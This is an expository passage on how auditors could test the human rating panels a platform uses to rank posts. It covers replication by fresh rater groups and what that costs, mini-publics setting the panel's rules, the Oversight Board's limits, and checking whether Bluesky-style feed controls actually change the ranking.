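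An auditor can test the panel's judgments directly by having other users judge the same posts. The auditor could take 400 pairs of posts that the operator's panel has already rated, with ten raters per post, and have two new groups of ten randomly chosen users judge each pair. Suppose the two new groups prefer the same post in 88% of pairs, but the operator's panel and a new group do so in only 78%. The new groups come from the same population, so their disagreements show how much panels of this size differ by chance. With 400 pairs, chance would rarely produce the further 10-point gap, so it would need another explanation.

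This audit requires 8,000 new judgments. At four minutes each, they would take about 530 hours and cost roughly $8,000 at $15 an hour, plus recruitment. At five hours each, they would cost $600,000. The auditor should choose the posts only after the operator has recorded its ratings, so that its staff can't take special care over that sample. The sample should also include posts that ranked low. The auditor should reword the question for some of the new raters, because a leading question would mislead both panels in the same way.

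A mini-public can't judge every post, but it could decide who qualifies for the panel, what question panelists answer and how much their ratings count. The weight matters because an operator could accept a fair panel and then give its ratings too little weight to affect the ranking.

The mini-public's decisions would bind the operator only if a contract or law backed them, which wasn't the case for the public consultations at Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta has agreed to be bound by its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but not by the board's advice on policy. The board consists of experts, and Pan and colleagues note that its many lawyers and judges have made it reason like a court and set narrow limits on its own powers. People drawn by lot would probably behave differently, but whoever wrote their briefing material would gain some of the influence the operator had lost.

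User choice avoids the need for one correct panel. On the social network Bluesky, users who distrust the company's ranking can subscribe to feeds built by other people. But most people keep the default setting on most software, so whoever chooses the default panel would still have the most influence. Stray and colleagues add that feeling in control is different from having control, and mention placebo controls. Users might report feeling in charge of their feeds even if a slider did nothing, so an auditor would have to move the slider and see whether the order of the posts changed.
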